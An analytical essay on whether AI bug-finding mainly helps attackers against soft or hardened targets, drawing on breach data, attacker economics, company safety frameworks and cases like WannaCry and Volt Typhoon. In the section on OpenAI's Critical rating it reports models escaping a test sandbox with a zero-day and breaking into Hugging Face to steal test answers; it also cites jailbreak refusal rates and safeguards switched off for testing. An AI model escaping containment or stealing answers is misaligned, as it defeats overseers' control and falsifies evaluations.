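The gap between finding bugs and exploiting them has narrowed most for people with full access to a leading model. Astra can find new bugs and build complete attacks on some of the best-protected software without expert guidance. Exploitation still takes longer and fails more often than discovery, but a forecast based on these models only finding bugs would be out of date.

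Public models can also exploit bugs, but their safeguards can keep people from using that ability. Wang and colleagues turned these safeguards off for their main tests. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit, and the filters blocked 88 percent of its attempts before it took any action. Determined attackers will try to trick a model into helping. In OpenAI's tests of such tricks, Astra by itself refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further filters behind the model, so fewer requests should succeed than these figures imply, although the Android exploits did come from a public model.

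Open-weight models matter most for criminal use because criminals can run them without the developer's filters. These models are already good at finding bugs. Lbath and colleagues cite a project in which 94.5 percent of the bug reports produced with DeepSeek V4 Pro on a real codebase were correct.

The GLM models have recently made a lot of progress in exploitation too. GLM 5.1 could not escape V8's sandbox on any bug in ExploitBench. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged the cyber abilities of its successor, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar to those of Opus 4.6. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, among the models Z.ai tested, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench.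 Lbath and colleagues found that GLM-5.3's rate of complete browser-engine exploits was close to Mythos Preview's.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the model's weights after two weeks of safety testing with selected partners. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in about three months. That result calls for caution because the benchmark's bugs were public and Astra scored much lower on newer ones. Lbath and colleagues count it as benchmark evidence only, so it does not show that GLM-5.3 could break into an up-to-date browser.

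The soft-target argument therefore matters most for attackers who use older or smaller open models, or who can't get a public model to write exploits. These attackers may find bugs they can't exploit on systems with modern protections, which would limit them to missing permission checks, injection bugs and devices that lack mitigations. The argument matters less for people who can use Astra's full abilities, because they can also attack well-defended systems. Attackers who use GLM-5.3 probably fall somewhere in between.

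The number of attackers who can find bugs but not exploit them may shrink quickly. AISI found that open models were 4 to 5 months behind the best closed ones on narrow cyber tasks, while Lbath and colleagues estimate about 8 months across 12 security benchmarks. If those gaps held, open models would match Astra's September 2026 abilities between January and May 2027. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

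## Whether one more bug helps an attacker who already has easy targets

Attackers whose AI models can find bugs but not defeat modern protections still have plenty of poorly protected systems to attack, but they had plenty before AI too. In the debate after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the objection was that criminals rarely need a new bug, because they can get into most organisations by logging in with stolen passwords or login sessions bought from other criminals. On this view, a general release of the model with ordinary safeguards would not have set off a wave of attacks. The exception would be companies like Google that already spend heavily on security, which would have many new weaknesses to worry about. The attackers who gained most would be sophisticated groups going after other sophisticated organisations.

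The objection depends on whether the extra bug causes harm that wouldn't have happened anyway. Suppose a ransomware gang uses an AI-found bug to break into a hospital. If the gang would otherwise have bought a nurse's password and broken in the same week, AI added no harm. If it would otherwise have attacked a different hospital, AI changed which hospital was harmed but not the total amount of harm. An extra bug adds harm only if it leads to an extra attack, or to a worse attack than the one it replaced.

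### How attackers were getting in

Breach records from 2025 provide a baseline. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, with data from almost a hundred contributors. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the investigations Google's Mandiant unit carried out in 2025, and SecurityWeek adds Mandiant's figure for stolen credentials. The table shows how attackers first got in.

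| First way in | Verizon, all breaches | Verizon, small and medium businesses | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 31% | 26% | 32% |
| Stolen or misused credentials | 13% | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing | 16% | 9% | 11% by voice, 6% by email |

Vulnerabilities came first in all three columns. In Verizon's data, they were up from 20 percent the year before and led for the first time in the report's 19 years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. The claim that attackers mostly log in therefore does not fit the recent data.

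Stolen logins still matter more than the table suggests, because the table counts only the first step of each breach. Passwork, a password-management company, reports that Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39 percent of breaches. Criminals called initial access brokers also sell ways into companies, including stolen logins. Kutscher found that an earlier break-in, often by a different group, was the starting point for 30 percent of ransomware attacks, twice the share in 2024. The median time between the first group's entry and the handover to the second fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

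Breach records also omit the routes that attackers could have taken but didn't, and the objection is about all the routes open to them. Attackers who stole a company's data through an unpatched firewall might also have been able to buy its passwords.

The high share for vulnerabilities also doesn't mean that attackers were short of them. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities in CISA's KEV catalogue, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and that the median fix took 43 days. The broader version of the objection, that attackers had more easy ways in than they could use, is therefore stronger than the version about logins.

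Old bugs do lose value, though. Munera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes Verizon's finding that the likelihood of attackers returning to a vulnerability they have used before roughly halves within 30 days, again by 90 days, and again by about nine months. After a year, it is about the same as for a vulnerability nobody has exploited. Some attackers still use bugs from 2016 or earlier, as the FBI's warning about Chinese hackers showed, but on average attackers seem to need some new ones. Munera also notes that attackers used 29 percent of the 2025 KEV vulnerabilities before anyone had publicly disclosed them.

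Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data, from November 2024 to October 2025, predate the surge in AI-assisted bug-hunting. The data therefore show roughly what attackers achieved without it.

### Why most easy targets escape attack

Many people with weak passwords don't get hacked, even though security is often said to be only as strong as its weakest link. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, argues that this is because someone who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts were worth.

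In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley makes a related distinction between scalable attacks, which take about the same effort however many people they reach, and targeted attacks, which take work for each victim. A targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are visibly worth more than average, and most people aren't. On this account, a vulnerable person with little to steal is fairly safe because attacking them isn't worth the effort, and one more way to attack them makes little difference.

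Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, apply similar reasoning to exploits. They model a mass attacker who already has a working exploit and is deciding when to pay for another. Their solution for the waiting time is

*T* = (1/δ) · ln[ *C*/*r* − (δ/(λ + δ)) · *M* ]

Here *C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* is what the attacker earns from each machine per period, and *M* is the number of machines the new exploit would add to those the old one can reach. Owners patch at rate λ, and δ measures how much less the attacker values money that arrives later. The formula applies when the expression in square brackets is at least 1.

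The attacker waits longer if the exploit is expensive and a shorter time if it opens up many new machines. A bug in a program version the attacker can already exploit adds no new machines, so *M* is zero and the wait is longest. Allodi and colleagues therefore predict that mass attackers will keep one reliable exploit for each software version and ignore the other bugs in that version.

They tested the model on records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They looked at pairs of attacks on the same computer and checked whether the later attack used the same vulnerability. It usually did for every type of software, although the results for servers were less clear in other respects. It took about 800 days before a computer was as likely to face an attack on a new vulnerability as on the old one. Earlier research they cite found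 that attackers on the web were using only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities then in public databases.

This is good evidence that mass attackers once had far more bugs than they wanted. But Symantec's data date from 2013 or earlier and include only attacks that its software recognised, so they probably miss some new exploits. An 800-day cycle is also hard to reconcile with Verizon's finding that interest in a bug fades within a year. The model deliberately leaves out specialist groups that pursue a few valuable targets.

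The theory also depends on exploits being expensive, which AI may change. Suppose an exploit costs as much as the attacker earns from 10,000 machines in one period, and it adds no new machines. By the formula, the wait would be a quarter shorter if AI cut the cost by 90 percent, and would disappear if AI cut it by 99.99 percent. Allodi and colleagues note that as the cost approaches zero, their attacker becomes the all-powerful attacker of older security theory, who might use any bug at any time.

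Bug discovery alone would not have this effect on mass attackers, because they mostly use bugs that others have already published and so pay little or nothing for discovery. AI would also have to make the exploits cheaper.

### When bugs are the bottleneck

An attacker can carry out break-ins until they run out of either ways in or the capacity to use them. That capacity includes the people who choose victims, move through their networks and collect the money. In this example, the figures are invented and each usable bug gives access to at least one worthwhile victim a month.

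| Attacker | Ways in | Capacity per month | Break-ins per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal crew | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| The same crew with 100 more bugs | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| The same crew with AI doing most of its work | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Spy agency facing one hardened target | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same agency with one working exploit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The crew gains nothing from 100 more bugs, but AI that raises its capacity to 200 break-ins a month gives it 180 more than it has now. The spy agency has the staff but no way in, so a single exploit would let it in. However, finding a bug in a hardened target may not be enough to produce that exploit.

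AI bug discovery can raise the crew's capacity a little by saving the time it spends looking for bugs. If the crew spends a share *s* of its working time on this and AI reduces that time to nothing, its capacity rises from 20 to

20 / (1 − *s*)

If AI took over all the bug finding, a crew that spends 10 percent of its time on that work could manage about 22 break-ins instead of 20. A crew that spends half its time on it could manage 40. To reach 200, the crew would need AI to take over 90 percent of its work, including much of what happens after the break-in.

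The example understates the value of bug discovery by treating all bugs as equally good. A crew that can attack only 20 victims will choose the best 20 it can reach, so a new bug helps if it is better than the worst one the crew currently uses. Suppose each victim is worth $10,000, and a new bug in software used by banks lets the crew replace five of them with victims worth $50,000 each. The crew still breaks into 20 organisations, but it makes $200,000 more. In the terms Murray and colleagues use, this is target uplift without volume uplift.

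Capacity also matters much less for a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next by itself, because the attackers don't need staff for each victim. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes the WannaCry attack of 2017, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. The attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom, so an attacker's profits can be a very poor guide to the harm.

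Soft targets were also abundant in 2017, yet one additional exploit made an enormous difference to the attackers behind WannaCry. It was a working exploit, though, rather than just a bug, and the US National Security Agency had known about it for years before hackers leaked it.

### Whether a shortage of labour protected small victims

Attackers may have left many bugs unexploited because they lacked skilled people, rather than because they already had enough bugs. In 2025, CISA added about 240 vulnerabilities to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, while about 4,000 newly published ones were rated critical, or about 17 for each addition to the catalogue. If a lack of skilled labour explains the difference and AI can supply that labour, attackers could soon exploit many more of these bugs and go after victims who were never worth a skilled person's time.

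The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 240 are not simply a subset of the 4,000. CISA also adds older and less severe vulnerabilities to the catalogue. Software with a critical vulnerability may also have few users. According to Allodi and colleagues, severity scores are a poor guide to which bugs attackers use.

An attacker who is satisfied with their existing exploits would leave just as many bugs unused as one who is too busy to exploit them. Once AI reduces the work of exploiting bugs, only the busy attacker should exploit more of them.

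Exploitation has risen since then. Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (2026) reports that Google counted 127 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a rise from about 11 a month to about 18. This suggests that at least some attackers had been too busy, but it is far less than a 17-fold increase. By September, the public list had gained more than 67,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, and attackers were known to have used about one in 500 of them.

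Murphy and Stone give other evidence that labour was scarce. Leaked records show that the Conti ransomware group advertised jobs requiring considerable skill. People with that skill can often earn a good living legally, and attackers who do a lot of damage risk arrest. Murphy and Stone expect AI to ease all these limits by doing more of the work, helping less skilled people take part, and removing some of the habits and reused code that investigators use to identify attackers.

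Murphy and Stone worry most about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. In a UK government survey, 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Murphy and Stone argue that many such businesses have got by because attackers didn't bother with them. Relying on that was a reasonable gamble while attacks needed skilled people, but it becomes a bad one if AI makes attacks cheap.

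The argument is plausible, but attackers were already targeting small firms. Small and medium-sized businesses account for close to a third of the confirmed breaches in Verizon's data (7,152). Verizon found that 69 percent of ransomware victims didn't pay. A gang that uses AI to attack ten times as many small companies would still have to negotiate with them and launder the money, and these tasks could become the new bottleneck.

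The blog post *Failure got cheap* describes a simple model from Carlini and other researchers that helps to separate cheap discovery from cheap exploitation. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the bug and writing the exploit. Suppose an obscure accounting program has 2,000 users, each worth $5 to a criminal, and finding and exploiting a bug in it costs $15,000. The attack would lose $5,000, so nobody attempts it. Free discovery turns that loss into a $7,000 profit if finding the bug accounted for $12,000 of the cost, but still leaves a $2,000 loss if writing the exploit did.

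Bug discovery therefore exposes small victims mainly where discovery was the expensive part, as with missing permission checks in web applications.

Attackers sometimes compete for the same victims. The criminals behind exploit_agent, for example, had a script for deleting rivals' webshells. If ten crews are already competing for 100 vulnerable companies, a new bug that AI finds in those companies' software may help one crew get there first without creating any more victims. A forecaster who measures AI's uplift to a single crew could therefore overestimate how much it adds to total harm.

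Competition can also make attackers want new bugs. If everyone uses the same few bugs, targets are more likely to have patched them or to have intruders already, while a crew with its own bug has its targets to itself for a while. The work-averse attackers in the Symantec data could put off adopting new exploits because old ones kept working, but a crew that loses victims to faster rivals can't wait.

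### If defenders find the bugs first

Defenders can also use AI to find bugs, and some researchers expect this to favour defenders in the long run. Large programs used to contain far more bugs than anyone had time to find, so an attacker and a defender searching separately seldom found the same ones, and attackers could keep using most of theirs. If AI lets defenders find nearly all the bugs, attackers will have few zero-days left.

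This can be put in numbers. Suppose a program has 100 serious bugs, attackers find a share *a* of them and defenders find a share *d*, independently of each other. If every user installs every fix at once, attackers can use only the bugs that defenders missed:

100 · *a* · (1 − *d*)

If nobody installs any fixes, attackers can use every bug that either side has found, because a published fix also reveals the bug:

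100 · [1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)]

| Attackers find | Defenders find | Usable if everyone patches at once | Usable if nobody patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 80% | 80% | 16 | 96 |
| 95% | 95% | 5 | almost 100 |
| 50% | 95% | 2 or 3 | 97 or 98 |

Even with perfect patching, equal progress in finding bugs helps attackers at first. They have the most usable bugs when each side finds half, and fall back to their starting number only when each side finds 95 percent. Defenders do better if they get access to the best models first, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, or if both sides use similar models and so find the same bugs. If both sides found exactly the same bugs, defenders could fix everything the attackers knew about.

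The optimistic case does not extend to the last column. If a router never gets updates, every bug that defenders find and publish helps only attackers. Developers can avoid this by finding bugs before release, but that doesn't protect devices people already own.

These are numbers of usable bugs, not attacks. The crew that already has 400 would gain little from having 25 instead of 5 in one more program, unless the new bugs were better than its old ones. Each new bug would matter more to an attacker who wants to get into one particular organisation and has no way in.

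### Exploited zero-days in 2026

If attackers were short of good bugs, AI discovery should increase the number of zero-days they use. Google's threat researchers did record an increase.

| Period | Zero-days exploited | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 8 |
| 2024 | 78 | 7 |
| 2025 | 90 | 8 |
| Earlier in 2026 | | 11 |
| August 2026 | 22 | 22 |

The yearly totals come from *Look What You Made Us Patch* by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), who thought in March that the numbers were stabilising. Otto reports the later figures. If zero-days turned up independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 440 months. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although attackers sometimes use several zero-days in one attack, which makes such months more common than this estimate suggests.

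Google can't tell from the count how much of the rise is due to AI, because an exploit seldom shows how attackers found the bug. Defenders may also have become better at noticing zero-day attacks, partly by using AI themselves. And more zero-days do not necessarily mean more victims, because attackers may have used them against organisations they would have broken into some other way.

Google's explanation in September, quoted by Greig, was that attackers were quickly turning high-risk bugs into exploits, not that there was "a flood of new zero-days". The figures suggest that both the exploitation of such bugs and the use of zero-days grew. At 11 a month from January to July and 22 in August, attackers would have used about 99 zero-days by the end of August. If Google's counts all use the same definitions, that is about 70 percent of the 141 exploited vulnerabilities, almost the same share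 as in 2025.

One case connects AI discovery to real attacks more directly. Hacktron AI's research agent, working without human help, found a vulnerability in BeyondTrust software. The vulnerability became public in February 2026, and Greig reports that Google saw one group exploiting it within four days and five more within a week. The groups stole data, installed further malware and used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

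At least six groups used this bug even though they had thousands of others to choose from, which counts against the idea that attackers have all the bugs they want. But the AI belonged to researchers, and the groups learned about the bug from the disclosure. Google's account doesn't establish whether the groups used AI to exploit the bug, or whether they would have attacked the same organisations anyway.

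The clearest evidence about how attackers use AI comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched malicious users' requests to Claude to a standard list of attack techniques, and they shared some results with Verizon. Munera reports that the data covered 793 users whom Anthropic acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user sought help with about 15 techniques. Verizon found that most of the AI-assisted malware work involved well-known methods, with a median of 55 existing malicious programs that did the same thing. Less than 2.5 percent involved methods with at most one known example.

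These attackers mostly used AI to do familiar work faster, which fits the view that they were limited more by capacity than by a shortage of bugs. But Anthropic could study only people who used its own models and got caught, and its data predate Mythos Preview. Verizon warned that its own assessment might already be out of date, according to Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*.

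SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a campaign from the second quarter of 2026 in which an attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. The agents scanned for passwords and keys, fixed their own technical problems and changed internet addresses without an operator. They compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. AI added capacity after the break-in, so a better supply of bugs would not have replaced it. The stolen credentials could also give attackers thousands of new ways to log in, which would make the next bug slightly less valuable.

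## Whether strategic attacks require defeating hardened targets

The best reason to think that hardened targets matter most is that some attackers, usually governments, need a specific victim. A spy agency that wants a particular minister's messages can't settle for someone else's, whereas a ransomware gang that finds one hospital well protected can attack another.

A cyberattack has a strategic effect if it gives the attacker lasting access to chosen government, military or infrastructure systems, or if it causes disruption on a national scale. Strategic uplift is the difference AI makes to an attacker's chances of achieving such an effect. To gain lasting access, an attacker must get into those particular systems and stay there unnoticed. An attacker who wants to disrupt a whole country may be able to hit any weak systems, as long as enough important ones fail together.

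### When a softer victim won't do

Suppose one organisation in ten has an easy way in. An attacker who will take any victim needs about ten tries on average to find one of these organisations, but there is only a 10 percent chance that a particular ministry is among them. If the ministry has no easy way in, a bug in a router it doesn't use won't help the attacker.

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, shows how much an attacker may have to do to reach a hardened target. Most experts believe that the US and Israel built it to sabotage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The computers that controlled the centrifuges were not connected to the internet, so the worm spread on USB sticks and across internal networks. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reports that the worm used four Windows zero-days. It also carried digital signatures made with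 keys stolen from two hardware companies, so that Windows would trust it. Once it reached the right equipment, it changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the changes from the plant's engineers.

Up-to-date phones can be just as difficult. In 2021 the Canadian research group Citizen Lab discovered an exploit from the Israeli spyware company NSO Group that infected iPhones through Apple's messaging service without the owner tapping anything. Google's Project Zero found that the exploit used a flaw in the code for an old image format to build a small virtual computer in the phone's memory. In 2024 the exploit dealer Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone without a tap from its owner. Buyers would hardly pay so much if they had an easier way in.

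These cases support a strong version of the hardened-target argument. People who expect governments to attack them tend to protect their systems, so the most valuable systems are often the hardest to enter. A few rich states can already pay for the exploits they need. AI could give many poorer states and criminal groups the same ability, but only if it can defeat hardened targets, because finding bugs alone would give them crashes rather than working exploits. Shehada and Qian's Android exploits, which cost less than $2,000 each, suggest that prices are already falling, although they still need a malicious app on the phone.

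### What company thresholds say about targets

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to making this argument policy. A model can reach each of the framework's top two cyber levels in either of two ways.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| First route | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Finds and builds zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, without human help |
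| Second route | Automates finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal |
| Expected harm | Many more attacks of existing kinds | Catastrophe caused by a single actor, for example through military or industrial systems |
| Safeguards required | Before release, with some during development | Throughout development as well as before release |

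High is therefore mostly about scale and Critical about new kinds of threat. Attacks on soft targets alone could qualify a model for High but never for Critical.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) defines High more strictly than the framework does, as the ability either to develop remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to help significantly with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A model that automated attacks on abandoned routers might meet the framework's definition but not this one.

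The amount of harm required varies even more. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. WannaCry, which caused more than $4 billion in losses, falls far short. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so it would include an attack as damaging as WannaCry.

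Other companies put less weight on how hardened the target is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. It focuses mainly on harms as bad as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which no cyberattack has yet come close to causing. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models' capabilities into tiers.

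Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the cyber level if it gave enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. That wording doesn't mention the target's defences, so attacks on soft targets could count if they did enough damage. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do, because releasing one more model may add little risk.

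Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* said a model crossed the threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe, but under its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the model only has to "substantially contribute". Under the old wording, Meta could have argued that a model was below the threshold because skilled hackers could manage the same attack without it, but that argument is much weaker now. Meta's earlier list of catastrophic outcomes included both an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network and widespread economic damage from fraud, which doesn't require defeating a hardened target.

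According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers typically start by identifying the worst outcomes and may look to past disasters such as NotPetya, a destructive worm released in 2017. This method doesn't necessarily lead developers to focus on attacks against hardened targets, because NotPetya spread mainly through stolen passwords and bugs Microsoft had already patched.

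### OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical

OpenAI had treated its strongest models as High since February 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the GPT-5.6 models the same rating on July 9. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had escaped from a test environment. They used a zero-day to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

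*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several AI safety experts said the models seemed to have reached the Critical threshold. The founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, thought a plain reading of the threshold supported this. But the founder also thought the phrase "all severity levels" was open to dispute, because it might require more serious exploits, such as one that gives control of an operating system's kernel.

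That objection applies only to the first route to Critical. The models might have qualified under the second if they used a new kind of attack and Hugging Face was a hardened target, but OpenAI's framework doesn't explain how to judge either condition. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models had reached Critical.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in, and repeated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached Critical, the first model it had given that rating.

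OpenAI based the rating on Astra's exploit benchmark scores and its attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and by September it judged the new safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days after announcing the rating, with tighter limits on advanced cyber work.

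Astra can defeat some hardened software, but it is less clear that the company's tests covered "many" critical systems, as the first route requires. In Irregular's tests, which add some breadth, Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases but never broke into a fully hardened target. One zero-day would have let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system.

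A Critical rating also doesn't mean Astra could achieve a strategic effect. OpenAI considers three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that lets a worm spread through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. Writing the exploit is a large part of the work in the worm scenario. In the other two, the attacker would also have to find the right systems and avoid being stopped before doing the damage. Astra completed nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59 percent. But these were simulations, and a real bank's security team might notice a failed attempt and make the next one harder.

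### Strategic access through old bugs

Chinese hackers have gained strategic access to American networks with much less. One group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, broke into telephone and internet companies. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA announced that Chinese government hackers had stolen call records and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information about court-ordered surveillance.

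In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries issued an advisory about hackers whose activity overlaps with Salt Typhoon's. The agencies reported that the hackers were having considerable success exploiting publicly known bugs, and that investigators had not seen them use any zero-days. The bugs included flaws in network equipment from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. Cisco had released a patch for one of them in 2018.

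Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, seems to be preparing for disruption. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies warned that it had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt essential services during a crisis or war, and that their choice of victims didn't fit ordinary spying.

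According to the agencies, Volt Typhoon usually got in through routers, firewalls and remote-access equipment, using both known bugs and zero-days. One confirmed break-in probably started with an unpatched Fortinet firewall. The hackers then relied on stolen passwords and the administrators' own tools, which made them look like ordinary staff. They hid the origin of their connections by routing them through a botnet made up mostly of obsolete Cisco and Netgear routers. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had removed the malware from hundreds of these routers.

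The clearest zero-day case involves Versa Director, a program that internet providers use to manage their customers' networks. In August 2024, researchers at the network company Lumen reported that hackers had exploited a previously unknown flaw in it. The researchers identified five victims and had moderate confidence that the hackers were Volt Typhoon. Control of the program might let an attacker reach many customers, which could explain why the hackers used a zero-day there.

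Both campaigns count against the claim that serious harms lie behind hardened targets. A phone company's wiretap records are as strategic as almost any data a spy could want, and the hackers may have needed only a known router bug to start working towards them. The agencies may have missed some zero-days, though. They said that not knowing how the hackers first got in was an important gap, and a careful attacker can delete the traces.

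But the same campaigns also weaken the case for large uplift from AI bug discovery. The hackers could enter phone companies with a bug that had been public since 2018, so they didn't need AI to find another. They also had the staff and patience to stay inside a network for years, which most criminals lack. New bugs would help them most where the old ones no longer work, and that would be true in more places if victims replaced their obsolete equipment.

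### National disruption from a patched bug

WannaCry caused disruption on a national scale without defeating any up-to-date system. The worm appeared on May 12, 2017, and encrypted the files on every computer it infected. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017). Hospitals in five areas had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The health service identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of more than 19,000.

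The auditors found that all the affected health organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Microsoft reported that the worm's exploit didn't work on Windows 10, its newest version at the time.

Experts at the US National Security Agency developed the leaked exploit. WannaCry's creators, whom the US government has identified as North Korean, only had to build a worm around it. So although WannaCry is good evidence that attacks on soft targets can cause national harm, it does little to support the claim that bug discovery alone is enough.

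An AI model that could turn a patch into that kind of exploit would be very dangerous, even if it could never break into a patched machine. Anthropic's tests on Windows patches don't establish that current models can do this, because all the flaws required the attacker to already have an account on the machine. The FreeBSD exploit did work over a network, but against a kernel that lacked important protections.

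NotPetya, which followed in June 2017, could damage patched computers too. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a tax program that many Ukrainian companies used. The worm spread through the same leaked exploit, and it could also log in to patched machines with passwords it had collected from infected ones. A company that had missed just one machine when patching could therefore still lose them all. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

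In the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, criminals used a stolen password, not a software bug, to log in to an old remote-access account that had no second factor. Their ransomware hit the company's office computers and not the pipeline's controls, but the company shut down the pipeline for several days as a precaution. Many filling stations ran out of fuel. The disruption was large because the pipeline supplies nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast.

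### From a soft supplier to a hard target

An attacker who can't enter a ministry directly may be able to enter through one of its suppliers. Suppose the ministry has 20 suppliers with some access to its network, and each has a 10 percent chance of being soft. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one supplier is soft is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^20 ≈ 88%

But compromising a supplier doesn't always give the attacker access to the ministry. If it does so only one time in five, each supplier gives the attacker a 2 percent chance of getting in, and all 20 together give about a 33 percent chance, still more than three times the original 10 percent. The ministry can lower that chance by limiting what suppliers can reach and by watching their connections.

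Even Stuxnet probably took advantage of softer suppliers. Symantec traced the infections it studied to five organisations in Iran, and Kaspersky later identified several as companies that worked on industrial systems. The controllers at Natanz were also soft in one important way, since they ran new instructions without checking who had written them. The attackers needed excellent exploits to reach the controllers, but they also needed to know how to damage a centrifuge without alerting its operators.

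The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that Stuxnet, which only delayed Iran's nuclear programme, required intelligence and planning beyond the reach of weaker attackers. A weaker attacker who found a new Windows bug would still have lacked most of what the operation required.

The attacker's chance of a strategic effect is the chance of getting in, *e*, times the chance of succeeding once inside, *s*:

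*e* · *s*

If AI made entry certain without helping at any later stage, the chance of success would rise from *e* · *s* to *s*, a factor of 1/*e*. An attacker who already gets in 90 percent of the time would succeed only about 11 percent more often, while one who gets in 5 percent of the time would succeed 20 times as often. Bug discovery can therefore offer little strategic uplift to a group like Volt Typhoon against poorly maintained networks, where *e* is already high. It could offer more against a chosen hardened target, but only if the attacker can also turn the bug into an exploit.

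The 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid shows how a campaign can fail in its later stages. Russian hackers cut the electricity to part of Kyiv for about an hour, but Joe Slowik of the industrial security company Dragos later argued that they had planned something much worse. They also tried to disable devices that protect the grid's equipment from damage, using a bug that had been public since 2015. They had a suitable bug, a soft target and access to the network, but the attempt failed because they had written the devices' network addresses incorrectly, a mistake that a test on similar equipment might have revealed.

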